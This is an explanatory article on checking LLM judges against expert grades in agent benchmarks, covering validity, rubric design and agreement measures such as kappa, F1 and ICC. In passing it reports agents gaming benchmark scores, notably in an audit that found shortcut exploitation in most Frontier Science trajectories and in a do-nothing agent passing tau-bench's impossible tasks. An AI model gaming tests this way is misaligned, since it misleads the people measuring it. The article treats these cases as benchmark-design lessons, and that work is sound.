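# Checking LLM judges against expert graders in agent benchmarks, and combining them with deterministic checkers

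## What an agent benchmark grades and when a grade is valid

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks and a procedure for grading attempts at them, which researchers use to measure and compare AI agents. An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it run commands, open files, browse websites and respond to the results. Earlier language-model benchmarks mostly asked for a label or a short answer, which a program could compare with an answer key. Agents produce finished work, such as a repaired code repository, a slide deck or a booked flight. Such work usually has many acceptable versions, so grading it takes some judgement, and the benchmark's scores are only as reliable as that grading.

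The running example is a small office task. An agent receives a data file, such as a company's sales records for one year, and must produce a workbook with a computed total, a chart and a one-page memo that explains the figures to a manager. A grader that suits the total may be useless for the chart and memo, because only the total has a single right answer.

### Outcome and process

An *agent run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final state. Model outputs vary, so benchmark builders often collect several runs per task. The *trajectory* is the record of a run, including messages, actions, tool outputs and screenshots. The *deliverable* is what the agent hands over, here the workbook and the memo. The *final state* is broader than the deliverable and covers the files, applications and databases at the end of the run, including changes nobody asked for, such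 as damage to the original sales records. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript". In the guide's example of a final state, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

*Outcome-centred evaluation* means grading the deliverable and the final state, regardless of how the agent reached them. Process grading means grading the trajectory instead. Anthropic generally prefers to grade outcomes because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designer did not foresee, and a check for particular tool calls in a particular order would fail those approaches. For example, an agent could compute the sales total with a spreadsheet formula or a Python script, and the choice would rarely matter to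 a manager.

Grading only the outcome can miss errors in the process. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of benchmarks for digital work, gives the example of CRMArena, where agents query a customer database but the grader checks only the submitted answer. A correct answer does not establish that the queries were correct. Some benchmarks therefore check the process too. ToolSandbox compares the trajectory with a list of events that must happen and a list that must not, and any forbidden event reduces the score to zero. WorkBench addresses part of the same concern through the final state, by comparing five databases with the expected result and counting unwanted changes. This detects damage, but it can't detect that an agent opened a confidential file if doing so left no trace in the final state. Checking for that requires looking at the trajectory.

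### Three kinds of grader

*Experts* are qualified practitioners, such as an accountant who reviews a financial model. They can apply the standard a real client would apply, including its unwritten parts. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects that Xu and colleagues describe, human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's deliverable at least as good as a human professional's. Expert time is expensive and slow to arrange. Researchers mostly use experts to produce *expert reference grades*, the verdicts against which they test other graders.

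A *deterministic checker* is a program that always returns the same verdict for the same output. Examples include database queries and unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with an expected value. Checkers are fast and cheap, and anyone can rerun them. But a checker tests only what its author thought of, and it may reject good work that takes an unexpected form.

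An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another system's work. It can grade free-form prose, drawings and designs, and in larger quantities than a panel of experts could. But its verdicts may change when the grading is repeated, they depend on the judge model and the wording of its instructions, and their accuracy is unknown until someone compares them with expert grades. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes judges that read a single prompt and answer, because they rate how correct the work looks without verifying anything. Newer judges can open the files themselves. In BankerToolBench, a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, the judge has the same tools as the agent and can run code to check the formulas in a spreadsheet. However, Xu and colleagues note that a judge that takes many steps can miss checks or become less stable.

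### A grader can be consistent and wrong

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated grading gives the same result, whether or not that result is right. *Validity* is the degree to which a grade reflects the quality or success it is meant to measure. People easily confuse the two, perhaps because reliability is much easier to measure, since it takes only a second run of the grader.

A case from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research, shows that a reliable grade can be invalid. The expected answer to one question was 96.124991…, and the checker marked "96.12" as wrong. It was perfectly reliable, since it would have given the same wrong grade every time. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on this benchmark and later 95%. The rounding rule explains only part of that increase, because the researchers also repaired ambiguous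 instructions, dealt with tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly, and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

LLM judges can fail in the same way. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had a small open model, LLaMA-3-8B, grade 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times. But its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters (1 would be a perfect linear relation, 0 none), and they were about 23 points too high. The humans agreed closely with one another, so noise in their ratings does not explain the gap. The results show that a stable judge isn't necessarily accurate, but they don't show how well a strong judge performs, because both the judge and the model that wrote the answers are tiny by current standards.

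*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a two-part test. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and change its verdict when an edit alters that quality. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits should matter. The judges kept their verdicts 94.5% of the time under harmless edits, such as a change of register, but changed them only 31.9% of the time under edits that should have changed the verdict. Overclaiming is subtle, and a judge might do far better at noticing that a sales total is off by a factor of ten. Still, most tests of judge bias cover only the first part, which a judge that always gives the same verdict would pass perfectly.

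### Outcome validity and task validity

A valid grade on one piece of work is not yet a valid benchmark. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two requirements. *Outcome validity* holds when a passing grade means that the agent did the task, and a failing grade that it did not. *Task validity* holds when an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. A score supports a claim about ability only if both links hold:

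target ability ⇔ task success ⇔ passing grade

A grade can be wrong in two ways. A *false pass* is a pass for work that experts would fail. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but never their shape or memory layout, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that it overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. A *false fail* is a fail for work that experts would pass. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, website changes after the release broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks, so one agent scored 28 points lower than it should have.

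The left-hand link can fail even when the grader is correct. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required an efficient sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The best known design was public, and the agent received full marks for writing it out, though it showed no sign of searching for a design itself. The network was correct, so the grade was accurate for the deliverable, but it was very weak evidence that the agent can discover such networks.

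The checklist's best-known finding concerns τ-bench (tau-bench), in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. In the airline set, 38% of the tasks are intentionally impossible. For example, a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the rule and refuse. The grader checked that the database was unchanged at the end, so an agent that returned empty responses passed all of these tasks and scored 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 35%.

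The empty agent's passing grade can reasonably be classed as a failure of either task validity or outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues introduce it as a failure of task validity, since the agent knows nothing about airline tickets. In their item-by-item assessment, though, τ-bench passes every task-validity item and loses its points under outcome validity, because the expected result is so trivial that an agent can reach it by doing nothing. If the task is to leave the database alone, the grade is right and the task is too easy. If the task is to recognise that the request is against policy and tell the customer, the grader passed an agent that did neither. Grading the refusal as well as the database is a practical remedy under either reading.

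Running a do-nothing agent before publication would have exposed the problem for almost no money. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* includes this test, and for benchmarks with an LLM judge it also requires evidence of the judge's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with humans. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven, flaws in task validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. Newer benchmarks also have flaws. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks and found evidence of exploitable shortcuts and of agents gaming the score in 67.0% of the trajectories from one of them, Frontier Science.

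### From unit tests to rubrics

Code was the natural place to start grading agents because it can be checked by running it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, has agents fix real bugs reported in open-source Python projects. Hidden unit tests grade each fix without human review. The fix must pass specified tests that failed on the old code, without breaking others that already passed.

Tests are hard to get right even for coding tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that a strong model often failed, taken from a version of the benchmark that experts had already cleaned up. Experienced engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that demanded details the problem statement never mentioned. The sample was skewed towards suspicious cases, but the flawed problems still make up at least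 16% of all 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken, some because overly strict tests reject correct work and others because the tests check too little and accept incomplete work.

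Meanwhile, benchmark builders had begun to include work for which nobody could write a full set of tests. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, covers professional deliverables from many occupations. A legal memo or a market analysis has no expected output to compare with, and the older automatic measures, which count words shared with a reference text, miss most of what makes such a document good. Benchmarks therefore usually grade this work with a rubric. An expert breaks the assignment into *rubric criteria*, each a single requirement in plain language that a grader marks as met or unmet, such as "the memo states the total and names the period it covers". *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted criteria per task.

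Grading with rubrics requires many more verdicts because each task has several criteria. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the finance benchmark BIGFINANCEBENCH has 15,656 criteria for 928 tasks, or about 17 per task. Testing ten agents with three runs each would require some 470,000 verdicts, and each new model would add tens of thousands more. Experts cannot grade that much every few weeks, and simple programs cannot check most of the criteria. LLM judges therefore took over the grading, well before anyone had established how accurate they were. Experts can still influence the grades by writing the criteria, and this seems to matter. The same survey cites a study, RubricBench, in which judges were about 27% more accurate with expert-written criteria than with model-generated ones.

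Some benchmarks still use deterministic checkers. In the overview by Xu and colleagues, SpreadsheetBench grades workbooks by rule, PresentBench uses an LLM judge to grade slide decks, and a growing number of benchmarks use more than one kind of grader, including Agents' Last Exam, whose tasks were designed by industry experts.

### Which grader for which part

The sales task needs such a mixture. A sensible first division of labour looks like this.

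| Part of the work | Deterministic checker | LLM judge | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Both files open; the original data file is unchanged | Little to add | Little to add |
| Computed total | Recomputes the total from the data and compares it within a tolerance; looks for a formula in the cell | Finds the total when its location varies | Decides disputed cases, such as whether refunds count |
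| Chart | Confirms that a chart exists and plots the right cells | Looks at an image of the chart and judges whether it is readable | Judges whether it would mislead a manager |
| Memo | Counts pages; matches the stated total with the workbook | Judges whether the explanation follows from the data | Judges whether the memo is fit to send |

Every entry can go wrong in one of the ways above. If the checker looks for the total in cell B14 but the instructions never named a cell, correct workbooks that put the total elsewhere will fail. Similarly, agents failed some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, because the tests assumed a file path that the task had not specified. An agent that does nothing passes the check that the data file is unchanged, so passing that check alone should never earn credit. If the data file already ends with a row of sums, an agent can copy the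 correct total without computing anything, which undermines task validity. An LLM judge that receives only the workbook's text may grade the chart without seeing it.

The right-hand column is harder to grade. Two experienced managers may well disagree about whether the memo is fit to send, and then it is unclear what an LLM judge's verdict should match.

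## How expert reference grades are produced

In a *validity study*, experts grade a sample of agents' work, and researchers compare another grader, usually an LLM judge, with the experts. Experts can disagree, as when two experienced managers differ on whether a memo is fit to send, so the reference grade depends on how researchers collect and combine their verdicts. Choices in the procedure can substantially change the measured agreement between the judge and the experts without making the judge any better or worse.

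### The steps of a validity study

The researchers begin by choosing agent runs. The sample should cover weak and strong agents, different kinds of task, and enough work that will probably fail. Suppose experts grade 200 sales workbooks and fail only ten. A judge that passes everything would agree with the experts 95% of the time, and a single mistaken pass would move the estimated false pass rate (the share of failing work that the judge passes) by ten percentage points. Before the experts grade, a provisional run of the judge gives a fair guess at which work will fail.

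Taking all the graded work from one agent causes a different problem. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on several sets of expert-graded work. One set, BioTAQ, has 48 open-ended biology questions, and every answer came from Mistral-7B, a small open model. A judge that grades those answers well may still miss a stronger model's subtler errors.

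Graders need to know the kind of work they are grading. A small pilot by Dev and colleagues suggests that non-experts can be less accurate than the LLM judge they would be used to check. Three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded the BioTAQ answers, all using the same rubrics as the experts. On the essays, the non-experts' grades differed from the expert grade by an average of 0.159 of the scoring scale, against 0.134 for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. On the biology answers, the average difference was 0.187 for the non-experts and 0.120 for GPT-4.1.

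The biology gap was no longer statistically significant once Dev and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual graders. The pilot does not show how closely a single expert would have matched the reference grades. Those grades combine several experts' marks, so any one expert would differ from them by some amount.

The experts should then get written instructions that say which files to open, how much rounding to accept and what to do when a file is missing. A pilot on a few items shows where experts read the instructions differently, so that the wording can be fixed before the full grading starts. Otherwise, experts who have only misunderstood the instructions will seem to disagree about the work.

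Experts should not know which agent produced the work they are grading, since a famous model's name may raise or lower their expectations. They should not see the judge's verdict while grading either, because some will shift their grades towards it. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, used a fixed order of screens to hide the verdict until annotators had graded. The annotators wrote their own rubric, then saw and graded the model's answer, and only then saw the automated rubric and score.

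At least two experts should grade each item independently. With only one, researchers cannot tell whether a disagreement comes from an error by the judge or a peculiarity of the expert. They also have no *expert–expert agreement* (how often two experts give the same verdict on the same work) to compare the judge with. In RAND's TwistDNA set, agents try to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software interface, and only one of three doctoral-level biologists graded each run. As a judge, GPT-4.1 differed from the biologists' grades by only 0.038 of the scale, but a second biologist might have differed from them by more or less.

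When experts disagree on a grade, they review the item together or another expert decides. This adjudication removes many obvious mistakes from the reference grades. Researchers should also keep the original grades, because the adjudicated ones can't be used to measure how often the experts disagreed.

Finally, some of the graded items must be kept from whoever tunes the judge. A developer who rewords a prompt until the judge matches 100 expert grades is partly fitting the prompt to the quirks of those grades. Dev and colleagues tried DSPy, a tool that automatically rewrites a prompt to reduce the error on practice examples, which in this case were synthetic. On the real essays, GPT-4o's error rose from 0.119 with the plain rubric to 0.333 with the optimised prompt. They suspect that the tool overfitted to the synthetic examples. Without separate expert-graded essays, the new prompt might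 have looked like an improvement. Keeping all runs of one task together, either in the tuning set or in the test set, is also safer, because otherwise the tuned prompt can end up containing the answer to a test task.

### Slips, ambiguous criteria and differences in standards

Careful experts still disagree after all this, for reasons that call for different remedies. Take the sales memo again.

- A slip: one expert fails the workbook because she overlooked the total on its second sheet. She changes her grade as soon as someone points to the cell.
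- An ambiguous criterion: the rubric requires that "the memo states the total", and the figure appears only in a small table inside the memo. One expert counts the table and another doesn't. They would agree if the criterion mentioned tables.
- A difference in professional standards: one manager expects the memo to warn that a single customer accounts for a third of sales, while another thinks the warning clutters a one-page memo. More precise wording would settle the grade only by picking a side.

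Pass and fail marks alone do not show whether graders disagree because of a slip, an ambiguity, or a difference in standards. Written reasons help identify the cause, as does a second round of grading. Disagreements caused by slips tend to disappear on a second look, and those caused by ambiguity tend to disappear after a clarification, while differences in standards remain after both.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which a grader may find more than one rating reasonable. Most validity studies use *forced choice*, which means that the grader must pick one option. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the grader ticks every option that he or she could defend. The paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), contains a model of how opinions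 turn into recorded grades:

O = F(E θ*)

Here θ* is the distribution of considered opinions, meaning the shares of graders who would accept only a pass, only a fail, or either. The matrix E adds accidental errors, and the matrix F describes which grade people pick when they could defend both but may give only one. O is the distribution of grades that the researchers see. The model does not separate ambiguity from differences in standards, because θ* includes both, but it does account for the distortion caused by forcing graders to choose one grade.

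That distortion can reverse the majority grade. Suppose that, of 100 experts, 30 would accept only a pass for the memo, 20 would accept only a fail, and 50 could defend either, and that none of them makes a mistake. If 40 of those 50 choose "fail" to be cautious, the result is 40 passes and 60 fails. If 40 of them give the memo the benefit of the doubt instead, the result is 70 passes and 30 fails, although the experts' opinions are the same. An LLM judge that settles such cases the opposite way would seem to be wrong about the memo, even though most experts could defend its verdict.

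Guerdan and colleagues prove that when there are more defensible positions than options to choose from, the distribution of graders' opinions cannot be recovered from their forced choices, even if no grader makes a mistake. The simplest fix is to add an "either is defensible" option and tell graders to use it whenever it applies.

### What a majority vote hides

Most studies combine several grades by majority vote, which works well for correcting slips. If each of three experts independently slips on 10% of items, the majority is wrong on 2.8%.

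Majority voting works badly when experts disagree because their standards differ. Suppose 60% of a profession would fail a memo and 40% would pass it. A panel of three would fail it about 65% of the time, so the reference grade depends heavily on who is on the panel. A panel of 101 would fail it about 98% of the time, which makes the grade very reliable but hides the fact that 40% of the profession would pass the memo. An ambiguous criterion has much the same effect, but researchers can fix that by rewriting the criterion.

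Adding up the grades preserves more information, but the total can be misread too. For HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, Dev and colleagues summed three human graders' marks into a score from 0 to 3 and treated the middle values as partial compliance. But a 2 could also mean that two graders saw full compliance and the third saw none.

These choices affect which judge a benchmark uses. Across 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. There is no particular reason to expect the same figure for spreadsheets and memos.

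In the first version's simulations, going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than any other factor. Slips had a surprisingly small effect on that choice, because they lower the apparent agreement of good and bad judges alike. But they considerably distorted estimates of how common a property is among the rated items. In an agent benchmark, the equivalent estimate is the pass rate.

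With response sets, researchers can count a judge as wrong only when few experts could defend its verdict. Experts may tick both boxes to avoid thinking hard, so it seems sensible to ask for a reason whenever they tick both.

### Experts differ over what to grade

The experts in the studies described so far shared a rubric, but those in Patel and colleagues' study did not. The benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions from business-school cases, such as whether a hospital should promote a brilliant but uncollaborative division chief. An LLM judge grades the answers against rubrics that a model derived from instructors' solutions. To validate the judge, three annotators with experience of grading in business schools worked independently on the same ten answers.

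All three annotators had the same case, question and instructor's solution, but their rubrics, which averaged 10.7 items, differed by 3.6 items between one annotator and another. Item counts are a crude measure of disagreement, because two rubrics of equal length may have little in common, and a longer one may only split the same requirements more finely. Only 46.7% of the pairs of human scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other, and the human scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

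Human and automated scores fell within ten points of each other in 40% of cases. Patel and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with humans nearly as well as humans agree with each other. This is fair, but three annotators and ten answers give only 30 pairs of each kind, and humans agreed with each other in just two more pairs than they did with the judge. Agreement between humans was also low, so matching it is not much of an achievement. Human and automated scores had a moderate correlation of 0.54, and the judge was on average 6.4 points more lenient.

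Agreement among the human annotators may have been low because they disagreed about what a good answer must contain, about whether this answer contained it, or both. Each annotator graded only against his or her own rubric, so the scores alone don't show which. A simple extension would be to have each annotator grade the same answer again with a colleague's rubric.

Some evidence suggests that much of the disagreement was about standards. When the annotators later compared their own rubrics with the automated ones, they classed 96% of the pairs as either strongly aligned or divergent but still valid, so they evidently thought more than one rubric could be right.

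They also rated 96% of the automated scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, compared with the 40% that fell within ten points. They gave these ratings after reading the judge's reasoning, and accepting a score after reading an argument for it is much easier than arriving at a similar score alone.

### Near-perfect agreement on narrow criteria

The Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, has 200 tasks that require agents to combine drawings, scans, charts and other files into a professional deliverable. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) report a study of 50 tasks, with one deliverable each. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict on 99.8% of criteria, and experts agreed with the LLM judge on 96.2%.

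The way the raters worked explains most of the contrast with the business cases. Three domain experts graded each deliverable independently, without knowing which model had produced it, and wrote a reason for every verdict. They used a rubric already written by another professional with at least five years' experience, and a second expert with the same job profile had reviewed the task. The rubrics average 71 criteria per task, and each criterion gives the expected value, tolerance or property. The raters' job was therefore closer to checking whether a report gives a particular figure within a set tolerance than to judging whether the report is good.

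Singh and colleagues regard near-unanimity as natural for such objective checks, but 99.8% agreement is still striking. If slips were the only source of disagreement, it would imply that graders made roughly one slip per thousand verdicts while searching complicated files.

The rubric's author and reviewer had settled any differences in standards before the raters began. The 99.8% therefore shows that experts can apply these rubrics consistently, but not that a different group of architects or radiologists would have chosen the same criteria, or that work meeting them would satisfy a client. If an expected value in a rubric were wrong, the raters and the judge could agree perfectly while marking correct work as a failure. One way to test the rubrics would be to ask other experts for an overall verdict on the same deliverables without showing them the criteria.

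Three details of the design affect the 96.2%:

- The study covered only criteria with importance weights of 3 to 5. Weights 1 and 2 make up almost half of the benchmark's criteria, and Singh and colleagues warn that the agreement may not carry over exactly to minor formatting checks.
- They removed redundant passing checks from high-scoring tasks to keep a balance of passes and fails. This probably made the test harder, since easy passes would have raised the agreement.
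- The human raters could open the task's input files, and the judge could not. The high agreement is thus also evidence that the criteria contain enough information for grading without the inputs.

The judge was also more lenient than the experts, which the overall agreement rate doesn't show. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that a majority of the three experts failed, and failed 2.1% of those the majority passed. It sometimes gave credit for a correct number that appeared somewhere in the deliverable even though the agent had committed to a different one.

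### Expert-written rubrics and agreement among judges

MKA relies on experts to write its criteria, which is expensive, so it would be useful to know how much is lost when a model writes them. Chandwani and Gupta (2026), in *Beyond Binary Correctness*, compared expert-written and model-written rubrics on LH-Bench, an agent benchmark whose tasks include turning designs from the design program Figma into working web pages. Three LLM judges from different companies read the records of 92 agent runs and rated how well the agent had worked, on scales from 1 to 5. They did this once with eight rubrics written by a model and once with four written by experienced front-end engineers.

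The average Cohen's kappa between two judges was 0.46 with the model-written rubrics and 0.60 with the expert-written ones. (Kappa measures agreement beyond that expected by chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.) Chandwani and Gupta also used half as many expert-written rubrics as model-written ones, which may account for part of the gain.

More importantly, both figures measure how much judges agree with one another, without comparing them to expert grades, so they are evidence of reliability. Judges could agree more closely and still make the same mistakes. The RubricBench result in the previous section, where expert-written criteria made judges more accurate, bears more directly on validity.

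When Chandwani and Gupta compared the judges with a human expert on individual runs, kappa was only 0.08 for ratings of the finished pages and 0.06 for ratings of the agent's process. The second comparison is slightly unfair, because the expert compared finished pages and never graded the process. This one expert cast all 135 blinded votes, so we can't tell how much of the gap would also have appeared with a second expert. On LH-Bench's other tasks, in which agents produce teaching videos and slide decks, a judge and human experts agreed in 52% of 275 comparisons, and kappa was again 0.08.

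The expert and the judges agreed more on whole systems than on single runs. On the web-page tasks, both ranked the agent built on Google's Gemini last of three. The judges gave the other two agents different average scores, but the expert's votes showed no significant difference between them.

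## How agreement between a judge and experts is calculated

After experts and an LLM judge grade the same work, researchers measure how well their verdicts match. The same judge can look excellent or mediocre depending on which of the usual measures they use. Suppose an agent has done ten office tasks with 20 rubric criteria each, which gives 200 pairs of verdicts to compare. The experts mark 140 criteria as met and 60 as unmet. The judge marks 135 of those 140 as met, but also 24 of the 60 that the experts marked as unmet.

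| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: met | 135 | 5 | 140 |
| Experts: unmet | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 159 | 41 | 200 |

### Raw agreement and the two kinds of error

*Raw agreement* is the share of criteria on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict, here (135 + 36) / 200 = 85.5%. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't distinguish false passes, which raise an agent's score, from false fails, which lower it. This judge passed 24 of the 60 criteria that the experts failed, a false pass rate of 40%, and failed 5 of the 140 that they passed, a false fail rate of 3.6%. A benchmark that relied on it would therefore overstate what agents can do, although researchers can use the two rates to correct the scores.

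*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, a 2026 paper, gives examples of such errors. One criterion required the agent to read a file before editing it. The agent edited a file it had created but never read, and the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, marked the criterion as met because it treated the new file as already known. Judges also sometimes added requirements that were not in the rubric.

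The *F1 score* describes how well the judge handles one class of verdicts. For the unmet class, precision is the share of the judge's "unmet" marks that the experts confirm (36 of 41, or 88%), and recall is the share of the experts' unmet criteria that the judge finds (36 of 60, or 60%). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 36 / (2 × 36 + 5 + 24) = 0.71

F1 is 0.90 on the met class, so a study that reports F1 should name the class. Judges with similar F1 scores can also differ greatly in what they miss, as *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) points out for models that select research papers. Suppose a second judge finds 54 of the 60 unmet criteria but wrongly fails 38 of the 140 met ones. Its F1 on the unmet class is also 0.71, but its false pass rate is 10% and its false fail rate is 27%.

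### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who never looked at the work would still agree sometimes. The experts mark 70% of the criteria as met and the judge marks 79.5%, so if both handed out their marks at random, they would agree on

p_e = 0.70 × 0.795 + 0.30 × 0.205 = 0.618

of the criteria. Cohen's kappa is the part of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judge covers, where p_o is raw agreement:

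κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.855 − 0.618) / (1 − 0.618) = 0.62

A widely used scale calls any kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", which sounds generous for a judge that misses 40% of the defects.

The correction matters most for a judge that marks every criterion as met without opening any files. Such a judge agrees with the experts 70% of the time here, because most criteria are met.

| Measure | Judge in the example | Judge that always marks "met" |
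|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 85.5% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0 |
| False pass rate | 40% | 100% |
| False fail rate | 3.6% | 0% |
| F1 on the unmet class | 0.71 | 0 |
| F1 on the met class | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be much wider than it is here. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges. On MT-Bench, where a judge compares two chatbot answers and may call a tie, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, and 10 points on RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. All three benchmarks test chat and preference judgments rather than agent runs, so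 we can't infer from these figures how large the gap is for judges that check deliverables.

Chance agreement can't explain all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is about one third, so raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.775, a gap of only 7.5 points. Their raw agreement excludes comparisons that humans called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap may come from judges that handle ties badly.

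Their finding about rankings is probably more useful for choosing a judge. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge's agreement with humans on one kind of task is weak evidence of its agreement on another. Like the small judge in Tiwari's study, Qwen 3 8B was consistent but inaccurate, with a test–retest reliability of 0.979 and a kappa of 0.289 on JudgeBench.

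### When almost everything passes

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of good and bad work. Suppose the experts mark 190 of the 200 criteria as met, and the judge keeps the same false pass and false fail rates. Raw agreement rises to 94.6%, but kappa falls to 0.50 and F1 on the unmet class to 0.53, even though the judge is no worse at recognising either kind of work. If the experts mark everything as met, kappa is 0 even for a judge that agrees with them 99% of the time. Norman and colleagues describe this happening with RewardBench, whose standard loader always puts the preferred answer first. The correct label therefore never varies, and every judge gets a kappa of 0. They had to randomise the order to get usable figures.

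Some researchers therefore replace kappa. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* uses Gwet's AC1, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports AC1 alongside raw agreement and a rescaled version of it. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, its chance term is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "met" marks from the two graders. This keeps AC1 high when one label dominates, which can be a drawback. With 190 criteria met, the judge that always marks "met" gets an AC1 of 0.95, slightly higher than the 0.94 for the judge in the example.

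Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the judge's accuracy on the two classes instead. Here that gives (96.4% + 60%) / 2 = 78%, and it stays at 78% however many criteria are met, as long as the error rates don't change. A judge that always marks "met" gets 50%. Balanced accuracy can be converted to Youden's J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, or 0.56 in the example. When two agents are compared, the judge shows the true difference multiplied by J, so a true difference of ten percentage points in criteria met appears as about 5.6 points, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both agents. A judge with the two error rates swapped would have the same J, so it seems best to publish the full two-by-two table, from which readers can compute any of these measures.

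*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, comes close to doing this. Its judge agreed with human annotators on 89.9% of the 278 criterion verdicts for which the annotators reached a consensus, with a kappa of 0.75. The judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators failed (a false pass rate of 16%) and failed 16 of the 202 that they passed (a false fail rate of 8%).

However, the sample was stratified by the judge's verdict, which can distort both rates. The annotators rejected 12 of the judge's 198 passes and confirmed 64 of its 80 fails. Suppose the judge passed 90% of criteria in the full benchmark, instead of 71% as in the sample. If its passes and fails were each as accurate there as in the sample, wrongly passed criteria would make up 5.5% of the total and correctly failed ones 8%, so the false pass rate would be 41%. Anyone who samples by verdict should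 weight the results to match the full benchmark before reporting error rates.

### Scores, correlation and absolute agreement

Many judges give a score instead of a pass or fail, and researchers often compare the judge's scores with the experts' by calculating a correlation, which doesn't change if one grader scores everything higher by the same amount. Suppose experts give four memos 1, 2, 3 and 4 points out of 5, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, although each of the judge's scores is a point too high. If a memo needs 3 points to pass, the experts pass two memos and the judge passes three.

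The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), in its absolute-agreement form, counts such an offset as error. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + grader variance + residual variance)

Grader variance is the variation caused by some graders being more generous than others. For the four memos, the ICC is 0.77. The ICC also depends on how much the work varies in quality. If the experts had given 2, 2, 3 and 3 points and the judge 3, 3, 4 and 4, the judge would still be exactly one point too generous, but the ICC would be only 0.40. It is therefore useful to report the average signed difference between judge and experts alongside the ICC, since it shows the offset directly.

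*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to test whether the rating scale affects agreement between human and LLM scores. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs each scored 150 items from six text benchmarks on three scales, all of which allowed fractional scores. The researchers then compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

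| Scale | Human–LLM ICC | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

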